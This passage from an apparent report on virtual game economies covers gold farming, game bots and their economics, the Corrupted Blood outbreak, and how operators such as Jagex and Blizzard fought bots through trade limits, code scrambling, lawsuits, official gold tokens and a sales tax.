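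*Understanding "Gold Farming" and Real-Money Trading* (Heeks, 2010) cites work that found that prices fell in EVE between October 2005 and June 2007, fell in World of Warcraft, and both rose and fell in RuneScape.

Players respond much more consistently to a given set of prices. *Rubicite Breastplate Priced to Move, Cheap* (Burke, 2002) describes *Asheron's Call*, another fantasy game, as it was around 2001. When shopkeepers in two remote towns paid 20% more than usual for loot, players found ways to travel there instantly and crowded in. Players also gathered around whichever monsters gave the most experience for the least risk, and left much of the map so empty that a traveller could walk for hours without meeting anyone. They traded in crystal shards instead of the official currency because the shards could be forged into the best armour. After the operator weakened that armour in a routine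 update, the shards lost much of their value.

Burke calls the largest group of players utility-maximizers, who calculated the best return on their time and copied any better method they saw. A smaller group thought this was too much like work and preferred to explore or act out a character, and a third, secretive group looked for exploits. An AI agent that works for a seller will probably act most like the maximizers, whose behaviour the game evidence describes best.

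EVE's staff economist, Eyjólfur Guðmundsson, told Scientific American that EVE might be a "laissez-faire laboratory" of a kind no country offers, and that its mineral markets worked as Adam Smith had predicted. He saw safety nets too, since players who kept losing could join corporations, EVE's player-run companies, for help. But his main example was the zydrine glut, which the developers had helped to end by cutting the supply. He had also recommended price caps, which were still awaiting a decision. He was the company's spokesman on the economy and had been there only a few months. The players' stockpiling is fair evidence that they reacted sensibly to a low price, but it does little to show that EVE's markets needed no interference.

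### When game behaviour resembles behaviour elsewhere

Vili Lehdonvirta, a Finnish researcher, objected to the whole approach. Heeks quotes his 2005 conclusion that "macroeconomic theories are not applicable in the virtual context", and that a virtual economy needs concepts of its own. The objection has good grounds, because computer-run shopkeepers create money whenever they buy something, goods may last forever, and nobody is unemployed in the usual sense. Terms such as output and inflation can therefore mean something different in a game, as the three estimates of Norrath's output per head show.

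Heeks disagrees and argues that ordinary economics, especially development economics, fits the trade in game currency well with little modification. Both views can be right, because economic models differ in what they assume. A model of supply and demand assumes only that people prefer more to less and respond to prices, as game players do. A model of a national economy also assumes banks, wages and a government that taxes, so it is more likely to fail in a game. The two sides later grew closer, and Lehdonvirta and Castronova wrote a textbook on virtual economies together.

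In a later article in *Game Studies*, Lehdonvirta argued that the phrase "virtual world" misleads researchers, and disputed Castronova's comparison of such games to a petri dish. According to an essay quoted in *The real world doesn’t exist (nor do virtual ones)* (2008), researchers should ask why they chose online games out of all the places where people socialise, whether they are justified in observing only what happens on the server, and whether their results apply to one game, to all such games or to something else entirely. Castronova's survey illustrates the problem with observing only the server, since he found his respondents on message boards outside the game. If players learn prices and make friends there, the game is not a sealed environment like a petri dish.

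Williams uses the term "mapping" for working out which behaviours are the same inside a game and outside it. A match on one behaviour doesn't guarantee a match on another, so researchers have to test each one separately. They also need to consider how players differ from the general population. International Business Times reported that about 80% of EverQuest II's players were men, and that players' average household income was $84,000, compared with $57,000 for the general population. These differences matter little for the finding that people buy from the cheapest seller, but far more for estimates of how much people would pay or how often they would help a stranger.

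### The Corrupted Blood outbreak

In September 2005, Blizzard opened a dungeon in its game World of Warcraft. The dungeon's last monster, Hakkar, infected players with a spell called Corrupted Blood, which drained health every few seconds and spread to anyone nearby. Experienced players could survive it for a while, but it killed weak characters almost at once. The designers meant it to stay in the dungeon, and the infection normally ended when a player died or left.

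Blizzard had overlooked the pets that some characters kept to fight beside them. A player could dismiss an infected pet and call it back later, still infected. When players did this in a crowded city, the disease spread to the characters around them. Shopkeepers and guards caught it too, and since it rarely killed them, they kept passing it on. Blizzard tried to quarantine the infected, but players ignored the restrictions or slipped away, and some carried the disease to other cities by teleporting. The company finally had to reset servers and change the spell so that pets could no longer carry the disease.

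Players reacted in different ways. Some healers rushed in to keep strangers alive, and other players stood outside the cities to warn people off. Many fled to the countryside. A few infected others on purpose, and some visitors came to see what was happening.

In *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds to shed light on real world epidemics* (2007), the epidemiologists Eric Lofgren and Nina Fefferman argued for studying the outbreak. Researchers cannot ethically release a disease to see how a city responds, so models of epidemics have to assume how people will behave. In the game, thousands of people had faced an outbreak without warning, and a computer could in principle have recorded every contact. Pets harboured the disease as some animals do, and teleportation spread it as air travel does. Lofgren and Fefferman proposed that researchers and game companies plan such outbreaks together.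 Kent cited their paper in *Massive Multi-player Online Games and the Developing Political Economy of Cyberspace* (2008) as an example of software glitches helping the study of disease.

The obvious objection is that death in a game is cheap. A dead character in World of Warcraft comes back to life after a short walk and perhaps a repair bill. Suppose a player will enter an infected city if

b > p × c

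where b is the value of the visit, p the chance of dying and c the cost of death. If a look around is worth five minutes of the player's time, the chance of dying is 50% and death wastes six minutes, the expected cost is three minutes, so the player goes in. Now suppose that the disease is real, that the visitor has the same 50% chance of catching it, and that it kills one patient in a hundred. The visit carries a 1 in 200 chance of death, and hardly anyone would accept that for five minutes of curiosity.

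The same person has followed the same rule inside and outside a game and reached opposite decisions. Game worlds can therefore show which way people move when risk rises, but they are poor evidence of how many will take a given risk outside. Rempel's figures for trade between EVE's regions show that players do avoid danger when they have cargo to lose, since a region's safety affected its trade more than its distance from the main trading hub did. For disease, the gap between behavior in a game and outside it is probably wide, because a game reduces both anxiety and perceived risk. Surveys during the 2009 flu pandemic, which *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment* reviews, suggest that people protect themselves more when both are higher.

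Gordon, Björklund and colleagues were more hopeful in *Halting HIV/AIDS with avatars and havatars* (2009). They use "havatar" for a person and their character taken together, and argue that this pair behaves much as the person would in a similar situation outside the game. They propose using virtual epidemics to study HIV, provided the virtual world resembles the real one in relevant details such as geography and transport. The harm of being infected matters at least as much, but no operator could make it realistic, and the simulated players that researchers now use in place of people have no health to lose.

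Low stakes also distort how people treat each other. Someone who spread Corrupted Blood for fun wasted a few minutes of a stranger's evening, and probably knew that Blizzard would end the outbreak. Counting such players would overstate how many people would knowingly infect others in a real city. But the healers risked just as little, so the outbreak may overstate kindness as much as malice. Anonymity probably adds to the malice, since a player with a bad reputation can start again with a new character.

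How the disease escaped depends much less on what players had at stake. The designers had checked what would happen to infected players, but the spell got out through pets, which the rules treated differently. Most of the players who carried it into the cities need not have meant any harm.

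## Gold farming and bots from 2001 onward

Gold farmers collect game currency for a living, and their employers have invested in computers and accounts. Both have more to lose than the players who spread Corrupted Blood, who risked only a few minutes of play.

Players had sold each other game items for cash since at least 1987, mostly as a spare-time trade in rich countries. *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"* (Heeks, 2008) traces organized gold farming to 2001 and 2002, when Korean entrepreneurs turned internet cafés into farms and American traders began hiring players in Mexico and East Asia. East Asian governments had invested heavily in broadband after the 1997 currency crisis, and some people who lost their jobs in the crisis had filled their time with online games. China soon had most of the farms. Workers there earned about $145 a month, typically for 12-hour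 shifts seven days a week, with meals and a dormitory bed included.

### How the trade works

*Crime Scene Reconstruction* (Kwon, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2017) describes how gold farming groups divide the work in *Aion*, a Korean fantasy game. A farmer's character kills monsters for the gold and items they drop, or gathers materials such as ore. It gives the gold to a banker, a character that hardly plays and stores the group's money until there is a buyer. It gives the items to a merchant, a character that sells them to other players and passes the proceeds to the banker.

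The sale happens outside the game. *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy* (2011), a report for the World Bank's infoDev programme, traces a $100 order for *World of Warcraft* gold. The customer is a fictional 34-year-old American whose job leaves him too little time to keep up with his friends in the game, but the amounts are estimates from a survey and interviews. PayPal takes $2. The retailer, a Chinese company with about 500 employees, keeps $30 and pays $68 to a workshop with ten workers. The worker who collected the gold gets $23 of that. The retailer then sends the gold to the customer's character through the game's mail.

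Workshops rarely had the language skills to sell to foreigners, and advertising was expensive. One click on an ad for "wow gold" could cost $6 to $8, so retailers often lost money on a customer's first order and relied on repeat purchases. Some advertised inside *World of Warcraft* by arranging dead bodies to spell out a web address.

Surveys found that about one in four players bought currency or services this way each year. Most buyers presumably had more money than time. On two *EverQuest II* servers where Sony allowed such sales, the average buyer was 34 and the average player was 25.

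### From hired players to software

The first workshops were very profitable. Heeks reproduces the accounts of a Beijing workshop from about 2005, with ten workers and a manager. In a month it spent $2,790 and produced 60,000 *World of Warcraft* gold, which it sold for $10,200, or $17 per 100. It would have broken even at about $4.70 per 100.

By November 2009, the price of 100 gold had fallen to 84 cents, mainly because new workshops undercut the old ones, according to Heeks's 2010 article. Workshops survived partly because workers collected gold faster. The Beijing workers had made about 17 gold an hour, but by the late 2000s workers could easily make 100 because the operator had added new ways to earn it. At that rate, ten workers would have produced 360,000 gold a month, worth $3,024 at the 2009 price. That would barely have covered the old costs, even if the workshop had sold directly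 to players.

Such thin margins made software attractive. According to the World Bank's report, a farm that used bots needed perhaps a tenth as many staff as a manual one. One industry expert estimated that bots produced 50% of the currency retailers sold, hired players produced 30%, and hackers stole the other 20% from players' accounts. Hired players kept the work that software did badly, mainly power-levelling, in which a customer hands over a character for someone else to strengthen, though some customers reported that the firm had used a bot for this too.

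### How large the trade is

Operators don't publish figures for sales they forbid, so every estimate is extrapolated from other data. Surveys implied that Western players spent an average of $10 a year, which Heeks multiplied by 20 million subscribers to get $200 million. Players on the two servers where Sony allowed such sales averaged $46, which gives $920 million. Heeks also estimated sales from farmers' wages, assuming that other costs and profits at least matched them. This gives about $520 million for 150,000 farmers and $1.4 billion for 400,000.

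Heeks's best guess was that gold farming was worth $500 million a year, probably no less than $200 million and possibly more than $1 billion, and involved 400,000 farmers. The number of farmers is an average of other people's estimates, most of them unexplained, so the calculation from wages is no more reliable than those estimates. Scientific American's *Gaming for Profits* later gave figures of at least $1 billion a year and perhaps ten million buyers.

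The World Bank's report reached $3.0 billion for 2009 by multiplying the number of paying players in each region by the share who bought and by what each buyer spent:

| Region | Players | Share who bought | Spending per buyer | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 7 million | 24% | $369 | $620 million |
| Europe, North America and Japan | 30 million | 22% | $369 | $578 million |
| China | 69 million | 25% | $87.50 | $1,510 million |
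| Other developing countries | 15 million | 24% | $87.50 | $315 million |

The $578 million in the second row doesn't match its inputs. Thirty million players times 22% times $369 is $2.4 billion. Using China's figure of $87.50 instead of $369 gives $578 million. If $369 is correct, the world total is $4.9 billion. But $369 comes from a Korean survey. The Western survey that Heeks used implies only about $45 a year per buyer, which would make the row about $300 million and the total $2.7 billion. The trade was probably worth billions of dollars, but this method can't determine how many.

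Estimates of jobs vary just as much. When IFC (2011), the World Bank's private-sector arm, announced the report, it said that more than 100,000 people earned a living from online games and small paid online tasks combined, a quarter of Heeks's figure for gold farmers alone.

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2018), in *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!*, compared the 2015 and 2016 trade logs of *Lineage*, a Korean fantasy game, with offers on the two websites that dominated sales of game currency and items in Korea. They estimated the trade in *Lineage* currency and items at about $60 million a year, equal to about 25% of the game's own sales in 2014. They detected the sellers on one of about fifty servers, the one where the trade seemed most active, so the estimate is too high if they extrapolated from that server. One account sold about half a million dollars' worth a year.

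### When a bot pays for itself

Suppose that an account costs C, that it earns r a day after running costs, and that the operator bans it with probability h on any given day. The account is still working on day n with probability (1 − h)^(n−1). Adding this up over all days gives an average life of 1/h days, so the average account earns r/h in its lifetime. It pays for itself if

r/h > C, or equivalently h < r/C

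If an account costs $10 and a bot earns $2 a day, the bot is profitable until the daily ban rate reaches 20%, when the average account lasts five days and only earns back its price. If the game's operator banned a tenth of all bots every day, their owner would still make an average profit of $10 per account.

If the owner replaces each banned account at once, a computer running one bot makes r − hC a day, or $1 in the example with a 10% ban rate. The World Bank's report describes a trade in "black accounts", which hackers steal and sell for much less than a new account costs, although operators may close them sooner. If a black account costs $2 and the operator bans 25% of them a day, the owner makes $1.50 a day, which is more than in the first example despite the higher ban rate. A bot on a $2 account earns back the cost of the account in one day.

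Some owners paid nothing for their accounts. The gold sellers Scott Hartsman described registered accounts with stolen card numbers, leaving the cardholder or the game company to cover the charges. Some games, including *RuneScape*, also had a free version, and *RuneScape*'s operator found tens of thousands of bots registered from China.

The operator can do more by making new accounts slow to earn. If a new character needs d days of play before it makes any money, it reaches that point with probability (1 − h)^d, and the condition becomes

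(1 − h)^d × r/h > C

With d = 10 and the original prices, the bot becomes unprofitable at a ban rate between 8% and 9%, instead of 20%. The change inconveniences honest newcomers, who have to wait too.

Bans can also raise r. If an operator removes many farmers at once, gold becomes scarcer and its dollar price should rise, so the remaining farmers earn more and new ones have a reason to join. Heeks found a little evidence that currencies regained value after operators acted, usually only temporarily.

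Few bot owners risked losing more than their accounts and the gold in them. The main exception was in South Korea, which in 2007 made selling goods that bots had gathered punishable by up to five years in prison.

### What other players lose

The most visible harm is that professional farmers crowd out ordinary players, and can harvest a scarce resource so efficiently that those players get hardly any. Bots are also poor companions, and sellers fill the chat channels with advertisements. The operator's losses are less clear because, as Kwon and colleagues point out, a bot account in a subscription game brings in a monthly fee and logs in every day.

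Theft does more harm to fewer people. Hackers empty a player's account and then sell it to a farm, so one theft supplies both gold and a cheap account for running a bot. *Crime Scene Re-investigation* (2017) traces thieves' trades between characters and places, and finds some characters handing items over for nothing and gold farmers collecting them. Buyers also take risks, because anyone who pays for power-levelling gives a stranger their password. On a site that rated more than 400 sellers, only five scored above 7 out of 10.

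Castronova estimated the cost of the trade at $1.50 per player per month and argued that this justified some control. Heeks notes that the figure is a guess. He objects that some players dislike the trade on principle without having suffered from it, and that others blame farmers for what ordinary players do. Some players enjoy hunting down suspected farmers. Heeks also counts the wages of workers who might otherwise have had no job, which matter in judging whether the trade does harm overall, but not in judging its effect on the game.

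### When bots raise prices and when they lower them

Players often complain that farmers cause inflation. In the equation MV = PQ, prices P rise if farmers increase the money M by a larger percentage than the goods Q, as long as V, the speed of spending, stays the same. If bots add 20% to the money and 10% to the goods, prices rise by about 9%, and if those percentages are swapped, prices fall by about 8%.

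Bots add the most gold to the economy where monsters would otherwise have gone unhunted. If another player would have killed the same monster, the bot has only taken that player's gold, and M is unchanged. Bots also raise V if the players who buy their gold spend it sooner than the players who would otherwise have earned it. Prices can then rise even if M does not.

A bot that mines ore lowers the price of ore, which hurts human miners but helps players who make armour. Once the price falls to what computer-run shopkeepers offer, the bot can sell to them instead, and they pay with newly created money. From then on, mining more ore mainly adds to the money supply.

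Price records are too sparse to show which effect is usually larger. Heeks found that a selection of *RuneScape* goods cost 5% more in November 2009 than in September 2006. Prices fell until late 2007, while farmers were probably most active, and rose after the operator redesigned the game to make farming harder. This is the opposite of what players who complained about farming would expect. The redesign may have affected prices in other ways, so this pattern is weak evidence that farmers had been keeping prices down. Kwon and colleagues, like many others, assume that farming causes inflation, but their trade logs don't establish whether it does.

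The currencies of eight games lost an average of about 85% of their value against the dollar between June 2005 and November 2009, according to Heeks. Game gold can become cheaper in dollars because more workshops are competing to sell it, even if a sword still costs the same amount of gold.

### What the trade logs show

An operator's logs let researchers study a black market in unusual detail. In *What Can Free Money Tell Us on the Virtual Black Market?*, Woo, Kwon and colleagues (2011) used a month of trades from one *Aion* server in 2010. They looked for players who gave away game money and got nothing for it in the game, as sellers do when customers pay with real money. These transfers made up 1.9% of 252,859 transactions but 62.2% of the game money that changed hands.

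Most of these gifts fell into two clusters with a total of 2,205 characters. About 11% of the characters only gave money away, 86% only received it, and 3% did both. Woo and colleagues interpret these groups as producers, buyers and brokers. On that reading, there were around 64 brokers, with about 30 buyers and four producers per broker. The brokers hide the producers, whose strong characters take the most time to replace. The 62.2% overstates sales because a coin that goes from a producer to a broker to a buyer counts twice. Woo and colleagues had not yet checked their categories against the accounts that the operator had banned.

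Kwon and colleagues followed *Aion*'s farming groups for longer, using three months of logs from one server where 39,854 characters traded in the first month. They picked out obvious farmers by hand and added characters that often traded with them. Then they used network connections to find the rest, since a workshop runs many copies of the game in one place. Over 12 weeks, the groups kept recruiting new farmers despite the operator's bans. Banning bankers disrupted the groups more, with fewer bans.

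The break-even condition leaves out the gold that an owner loses when the operator closes an account, and that loss helps explain this. If 100 farmers each make $2 a day and pass it on every evening, the owner loses at most $2 of gold when one of them is banned. A banker with a week's takings from all of them holds $1,400. But owners can use more bankers and empty their accounts more often. Kwon and colleagues note that groups already spread their money over several accounts, so the advantage of banning bankers might not last much beyond 12 weeks.

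Players in *EverQuest II* can own houses and decide who may enter or remove things. In *Trust Amongst Rogues?*, Ahmad, Keegan and colleagues treated these permissions as a sign of trust. They used nine months of data from one server in 2006, with 12,667 accounts, 151 of which Sony had banned for gold farming. The average farmer had given permission to or received it from 1.82 others, of whom only 0.29 were known farmers. The researchers conclude that farmers trust well-connected go-betweens and avoid trusting each other.

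The numbers support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. About 16% of a farmer's connections were with other known farmers, far more than if farmers had chosen partners at random, since known farmers held just over 1% of the accounts. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some of the go-betweens may have been farmers whom Sony had missed. They also report that farmers never gave permission to players other than go-betweens, but this is true by definition, because they counted anyone who exchanged permissions with a farmer as a go-between.

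### The comparison with drug trafficking

In *Dark Gold* (2010), Keegan, Ahmad and colleagues compared *EverQuest II*'s farmers with Caviar, a drug-trafficking network. They removed members of each network, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured how much of it stayed connected. According to an extract in Boing Boing's *Similarities between gold farming networks and drug dealing networks* (2010), both networks survived the removal of their best-connected members when this was less than 1% of the total. When about 5% were removed this way, fewer than half of the members were still in the largest connected group, and about half had no connections left.

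When Keegan and colleagues added the farmers' trading partners, including honest players, to the network, it became about ten times harder to break up. Farmers hide among ordinary trades, so an operator that wanted to cut every link would have to ban many innocent people.

This similarity doesn't show that gold farmers organise themselves like drug traffickers, because any network in which a few members have most of the connections will survive random losses and break apart when it loses those few. The comparison also covers only one drug network, and the known farmers are the ones Sony caught, who may have been the careless ones.

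### How the farmers adapted

Lee and colleagues found much larger groups in *Lineage*. They sorted the trading groups on one server by shape and checked how many members the operator had banned for using bots. In 19 large groups, which they classed as sellers, most members traded only with a few central characters. The operator had banned 66% of the members, compared with 10% of the main body of ordinary players. The method worked less well for 732 small groups of the same shape, which they also classed as sellers. The operator had banned only 23% of those members, and a player who sends goods from several spare characters to a favourite one would create the same pattern.

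Three quarters of the characters in the large groups played little, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a way to avoid detection. A bot that plays all day earns more but is easier to spot. Suppose accounts cost $10, and a bot that plays all day earns $2 and has a 15% chance of being banned each day. After subtracting the expected cost of replacing banned accounts, it makes 50 cents a day. If it plays half as long, earns $1, and its daily chance of a ban falls to 3%, it makes 70 cents.

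Other groups organised themselves to avoid a duty that *Lineage* charged on characters that traded through shops more than forty times a week. Some traders who lived by buying low and selling high passed their whole stock to another character when they reached the limit and took it back a week later, so the limit had little effect on owners with many characters. The operator had banned only 11% of these traders for using bots, about the same rate as for ordinary players.

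On new servers, many small gold-farming groups competed, but over a year most of them disappeared and a few very large ones took over. This could have happened even if no group learned anything, because bans and price competition removed the weaker groups and left those whose methods happened to work. A population of AI agents could adapt in the same way even if no single agent changed its behaviour.

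The bots were simple. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics*, found that they were detectable because they repeated the same tasks. It was their owners who adapted, since a ban removed only the account, and the owner could learn from it and keep running bots. The logs are therefore better evidence about people using cheap, replaceable agents than about agents that revise their own plans.

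The dollar prices of many game currencies jumped in late January and early February, apparently because Chinese workers stopped for the New Year holiday. Bots could have gone on collecting gold, but farms still needed people to play by hand, watch the bots and make deliveries.

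## How game operators fought bots, 2007 to today

Jagex, the British company that runs *RuneScape*, has tried most of the known remedies for gold farming. It usually announced what it was changing and what it expected, and sometimes admitted the results years later. Few operators have left such a full record, but Jagex wrote it for customers it wanted to keep, and nobody outside the company could count the bots.

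### A ban on gifts

A gold seller has to hand over gold and get nothing for it inside the game. In December 2007 Jagex tried to prevent such trades. Its *Trade and Drop Changes* barred players from gaining or losing more than 3,000 coins in value by trading in any 15 minutes. A customer who had bought a million coins would have needed 83 hours of trading to receive them. The limit applied immediately to certain accounts, mostly new ones, because farmers kept opening new accounts to replace banned ones. It applied to everyone else from January.

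Coins can change hands without a trade, so Jagex had to block other routes too. It had already altered duels, parties and shops. It then made valuable items that a player dropped invisible to everyone else, and put a dead character's belongings under a gravestone where only their owner could collect them. Jagex also removed fighting between players from the Wilderness, where the winner had taken the loser's goods, according to Engadget's *RuneScape's wilderness PvP and free trade have returned* (2011). Koster (2007) argued in a blog post that a game could get rid of paid transfers only by also removing healing, fighting in groups and every other kind of help between players, which went well beyond what Jagex did.

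Jagex's *A Word About Our Updates* concedes that the change would be tough on law-abiding players and bring in no money or members. The company soon relaxed the limit, and when the full ban began, it let paying members trade up to 30,000 coins out of balance, depending on how many quests they had completed, according to Jagex's *Unbalanced Trade Removal*. The lead designer, writing as Mod Mark in *Trade margin increase*, later raised the maximum to 60,000. Quests were a good measure because honest players complete them anyway, while a farmer would have to repeat them for every replacement account.

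Jagex reported a dramatic fall in the number of gold sellers before the limit applied to everyone. Heeks found that *RuneScape* prices rose after this redesign, which is weak evidence of the same decline.

In December 2010 Jagex let players vote on bringing back free trade and the Wilderness. They cast 1.2 million votes in under three weeks, more than 91% of them in favour, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *RuneScape Wilderness and Free Trade to return on February 1st* (2011). Both returned in February 2011. That October, *Update on our ongoing battle against bots* (shane12088, 2011), a fan forum post, reproduced a statement by Daniel Clough, Jagex's chief operating officer, who called the botting that followed "inevitable" and admitted that the war on bots was "not going in our favour".

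Jagex had therefore banned free trade and then restored it, and by its own account the farmers had left and returned with it. This is better evidence of a link than a single change, since a coincidence would have to happen twice. But bot software had also improved in those three years, which may explain part of the second wave. The vote shows that the restrictions were unpopular, but not that players preferred bots to restrictions, because Jagex had promised new measures against bots along with free trade.

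### The mass ban of October 2011

Jagex called 25 October 2011 "bot-nuking day". Many bots worked by reading the inside of the game program on the player's computer, and an update scrambled the program so that they couldn't. In *Bot-Busting and Bonuses For All*, Jagex's chief executive, Mark Gerhard, predicted that the update would hit 98% of bots and permanently stop the type that read the program.

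PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day* lists figures that Jagex gave at its fan convention that week. Jagex was banning 9,000 accounts a minute at the peak and had banned 7.7 million since the update. The article also gives 1.5 million bans for the day itself, but Gerhard had used the same number four days earlier for accounts already banned, so someone may have confused the two.

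Activity in the game fell by 60%, which gives a rough idea of how many bots there had been. Gerhard later said that an average player spent about two hours a day in the game, while a farmer's bot typically ran for 24. One bot therefore added as much to the number of players online as 12 people did. If bots made up a share b of the active accounts and caused all of the fall, then

12b / (12b + 1 − b) = 0.6

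which makes b about 11%. One account in nine could have produced most of the crowd. The estimate assumes that people played as much as before, but Jagex was running bonus events that week, and the update had also made the game slow for some players.

This lag was the main drawback for honest players that Clough acknowledged in an interview for Engadget's *Free for All* (2011) that December. He was "extremely confident" that *RuneScape* would stay free of bots. In April 2014, however, Gerhard, writing as Mod MMG, reported in *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions* that about 95% of bots had vanished overnight, but that their developers had adapted and the bots were back to their old volumes within a year. Jagex was banning them faster by then, so there may still have been fewer in the game at any one time.

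Jagex also brought back trade limits in November 2011, this time only for new free accounts. The limits spared established players and made each replacement account less useful to a farmer. Jagex's *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures* explains that most gold farming was in the free game, where farmers could use disposable accounts. A month later, Clough told the interviewer that free access had not been a factor in the bot problem. The November explanation is more convincing because it fits the company's decision to restrict free accounts.

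### Bot makers in court

A lawsuit can stop someone from selling bot software, whereas a ban removes only one account. The main American test concerned Glider, a program that played *World of Warcraft* for its owner. Its maker, Michael Donnelly, changed the program to evade Warden, Blizzard's detection software. According to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011), Blizzard sent lawyers to Donnelly's home to demand that he stop selling Glider. Donnelly asked a court to declare that Glider infringed no copyright, and Blizzard brought claims of its own.

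Blizzard argued that a computer copies a game into its memory whenever someone plays, and that a player may make that copy only under a licence. Because the licence forbade bots, Blizzard said, Glider users were breaching its copyright, and Donnelly's company, MDY, was responsible for helping them. The trial court agreed, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument in December 2010 in *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc* (2010). According to the law firm Reed Smith (2010), the court reasoned that using a bot broke the licence, but the breach had too little to do with copyright to make the copy illegal. If Blizzard had won on this point, a company could have used copyright law to enforce any rule of conduct in its terms.

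Blizzard won on another point, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that forbids selling tools that get around a technical barrier to a copyrighted work. The court held that Glider did this by evading Warden. NextGen Copyright's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010) quotes the outcome, in which the judges overturned everything else and sent one claim, that MDY had interfered with Blizzard's contracts, back for trial. Proskauer considered the ruling largely favourable to Blizzard, while Venkat (2010), in *Ninth Circuit’s Mixed Opinion in Glider/WoW Bot Case*, called it mixed.

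The ruling made an operator's legal position depend on its technical defences. MDY was liable because Glider evaded Warden, not because it played the game. An operator that only banned bots in its terms would have had to rely on contract law, which is of little use against thousands of anonymous players.

Jagex won a similar case against two brothers who sold a *RuneScape* bot called iBot. According to Patent Arcade's *Jagex Wins Court Case Against Bot Developers* (2012), the case took two years and ended with damages of more than six figures and an order barring the brothers from developing such software for Jagex's games again. They also had to hand over their customers' details. But Gerhard told Engadget the case had cost Jagex seven figures. Jagex said iBot had stopped harming the game in October 2011, when the company introduced the scrambled code, more than three months before the judgment.

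### Selling gold officially

Some operators tried to compete with gold sellers instead. Sony allowed sales for cash on two *EverQuest II* servers through an official market, the Station Exchange. One seller there earned $37,435 from 351 auctions, according to a report discussed in Koster's *SOE whitepaper on Station Exchange* (2007). EVE's operator introduced PLEX in 2008, Jagex introduced Bonds in 2013, and Blizzard introduced the WoW Token in 2015.

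Bonds and the WoW Token work much like PLEX. Players buy them from the company for dollars and resell them for game gold, and whoever buys one with gold can exchange it for membership. The resale creates no new gold, and the operator gets money that would otherwise have gone to a gold farm.

Jagex expected Bonds to do serious damage to gold farming. Its launch announcement, *An Important Message from Mod MMG*, included an imaginary gold farmer who complains that Bonds have ruined his business. A year later Gerhard, writing as Mod MMG (2014), wrote in *A letter to the RuneScape community from Mod MMG* that gold farming had almost disappeared from the main game. Jagex was still working to extend its efforts to *Old School RuneScape*, a separate version based on the game as it was in 2007.

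Farmers were certainly doing business in *Old School RuneScape* in 2021 and 2022, when seven illicit sellers tracked in *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* (Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva, 2022) charged an average of 49.5 cents per million coins. A Bond cost $6.99, and the study gives two prices for gold bought through Bonds, $1.45 and $4.17 per million. The second figure may be the number of millions of coins that a Bond fetched, which would make the official price about $1.68 per million, close to the first figure and around three times the illicit price.

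Bonds could undercut farmers only if official gold became cheaper, but the operator doesn't control that price, which depends on how many coins other players will pay for membership. The price of illicit gold depends on what it costs to run bots. To close the gap, the operator has to make illicit gold riskier for buyers.

Suppose an operator detects a share q of illicit gold purchases and takes the gold back, as EVE's operator does even if this leaves the buyer with a negative balance. A buyer who pays p per million and reorders after each confiscation will spend an average of p/(1 − q) for each million kept. With illicit gold at 49.5 cents per million and official gold at $1.45, the illicit gold stays cheaper until the operator catches 66% of purchases. Confiscation alone is therefore a weak deterrent. The threat of losing a character built up over years is much stronger, and in 2025 Jagex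 changed how it punished buyers.

Tokens can even help farmers, because a bot that earns enough gold can buy its own membership with it.

Blizzard went further with *Diablo III*, an online game about killing monsters for better equipment. In June 2012 it opened an auction house where players could sell each other equipment for real money, and it took a cut. It closed the auction house in March 2014 because buying equipment gave players less reason to hunt for it. Around the same time it stopped players from trading most of the best items. The auction house had brought the trade into the open, but it also let every player quickly get around the scarcity that Castronova thought people enjoyed.

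### A tax and an item sink

Jagex made its next big economic change in December 2021, when it added a sales tax and an "item sink" to *Old School RuneScape*. Sellers on the Grand Exchange, the game's central market, paid 1% of the sale price, up to 5 million coins per item. Items under 100 coins were exempt. For the item sink, Jagex used the tax revenue to buy expensive items from players and delete them.

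The drain in the money supply equation is only the part of the tax that Jagex doesn't spend, because Jagex returns coins to players when it buys items. If it spent all of the tax, the amount of money would stay the same and only the items would disappear.

Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues used a year of daily prices and trading volumes for about 4,000 items. The data came from RuneLite, a program that about 75% of players used to run the game. They could not control the changes, so they looked for similar items that the rules treated differently.

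Items at 99 and 100 coins are much alike except that sellers pay tax on only one of them. The study compared items priced between 80 and 120 coins in the weeks after the tax began, using the model

log(volume) = α + f(price) + β × (1 if the price is at least 100, otherwise 0) + error

where f is a smooth curve that the data determine separately on each side of 100 coins, and β is the sudden change in volume at the threshold. The estimate of β was indistinguishable from zero. At the upper threshold the tax doesn't jump but stops growing, so the researchers looked for a change in the slope of the volume curve. There they estimated that the tax cut trading by 6.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 13%.

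They summarise this as no meaningful effect on volume at either threshold, which understates their second estimate. Neither test covers most of the market. At 100 coins the tax is a single coin, and items worth 500 million cost far more than most players can afford. A 1% tax might matter more to traders who resell goods at prices in between for small profits.

To estimate the effect of the item sink, the researchers compared price changes for the items Jagex bought with those for other expensive items, a method called difference-in-differences. The first round of purchases began on 9 December and covered 34 items, and a second round a week later added 27. In the first round, prices rose by about 12% for the targeted items and about 5% for the comparison items, so the estimated effect of the purchases was 7%. The estimate for the second round was 14.4%. The researchers detected no change in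 trading volumes in either round.

Economists would expect a new buyer to raise prices, but the size of the effect is less certain. The study gives a range of 11.9% to 16.9% for the second round, while the standard error in its table implies roughly 10% to 21%. The choice of comparison items is a bigger worry. To avoid items that players might buy instead of the targeted ones, the researchers chose items whose prices had almost no correlation with those of any targeted item. But the method assumes that prices in both groups would have moved together without the purchases, which is doubtful for items whose prices don't normally do so. Prices in the two groups had at least followed similar trends beforehand.

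The tax also raised costs for gold farmers who sold what their bots gathered on the Grand Exchange. But the illicit price of gold stayed between 45 and 58 cents per million over the whole period, and statistical tests found no break in its average or spread. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues conclude that the changes barely affected the illicit market.

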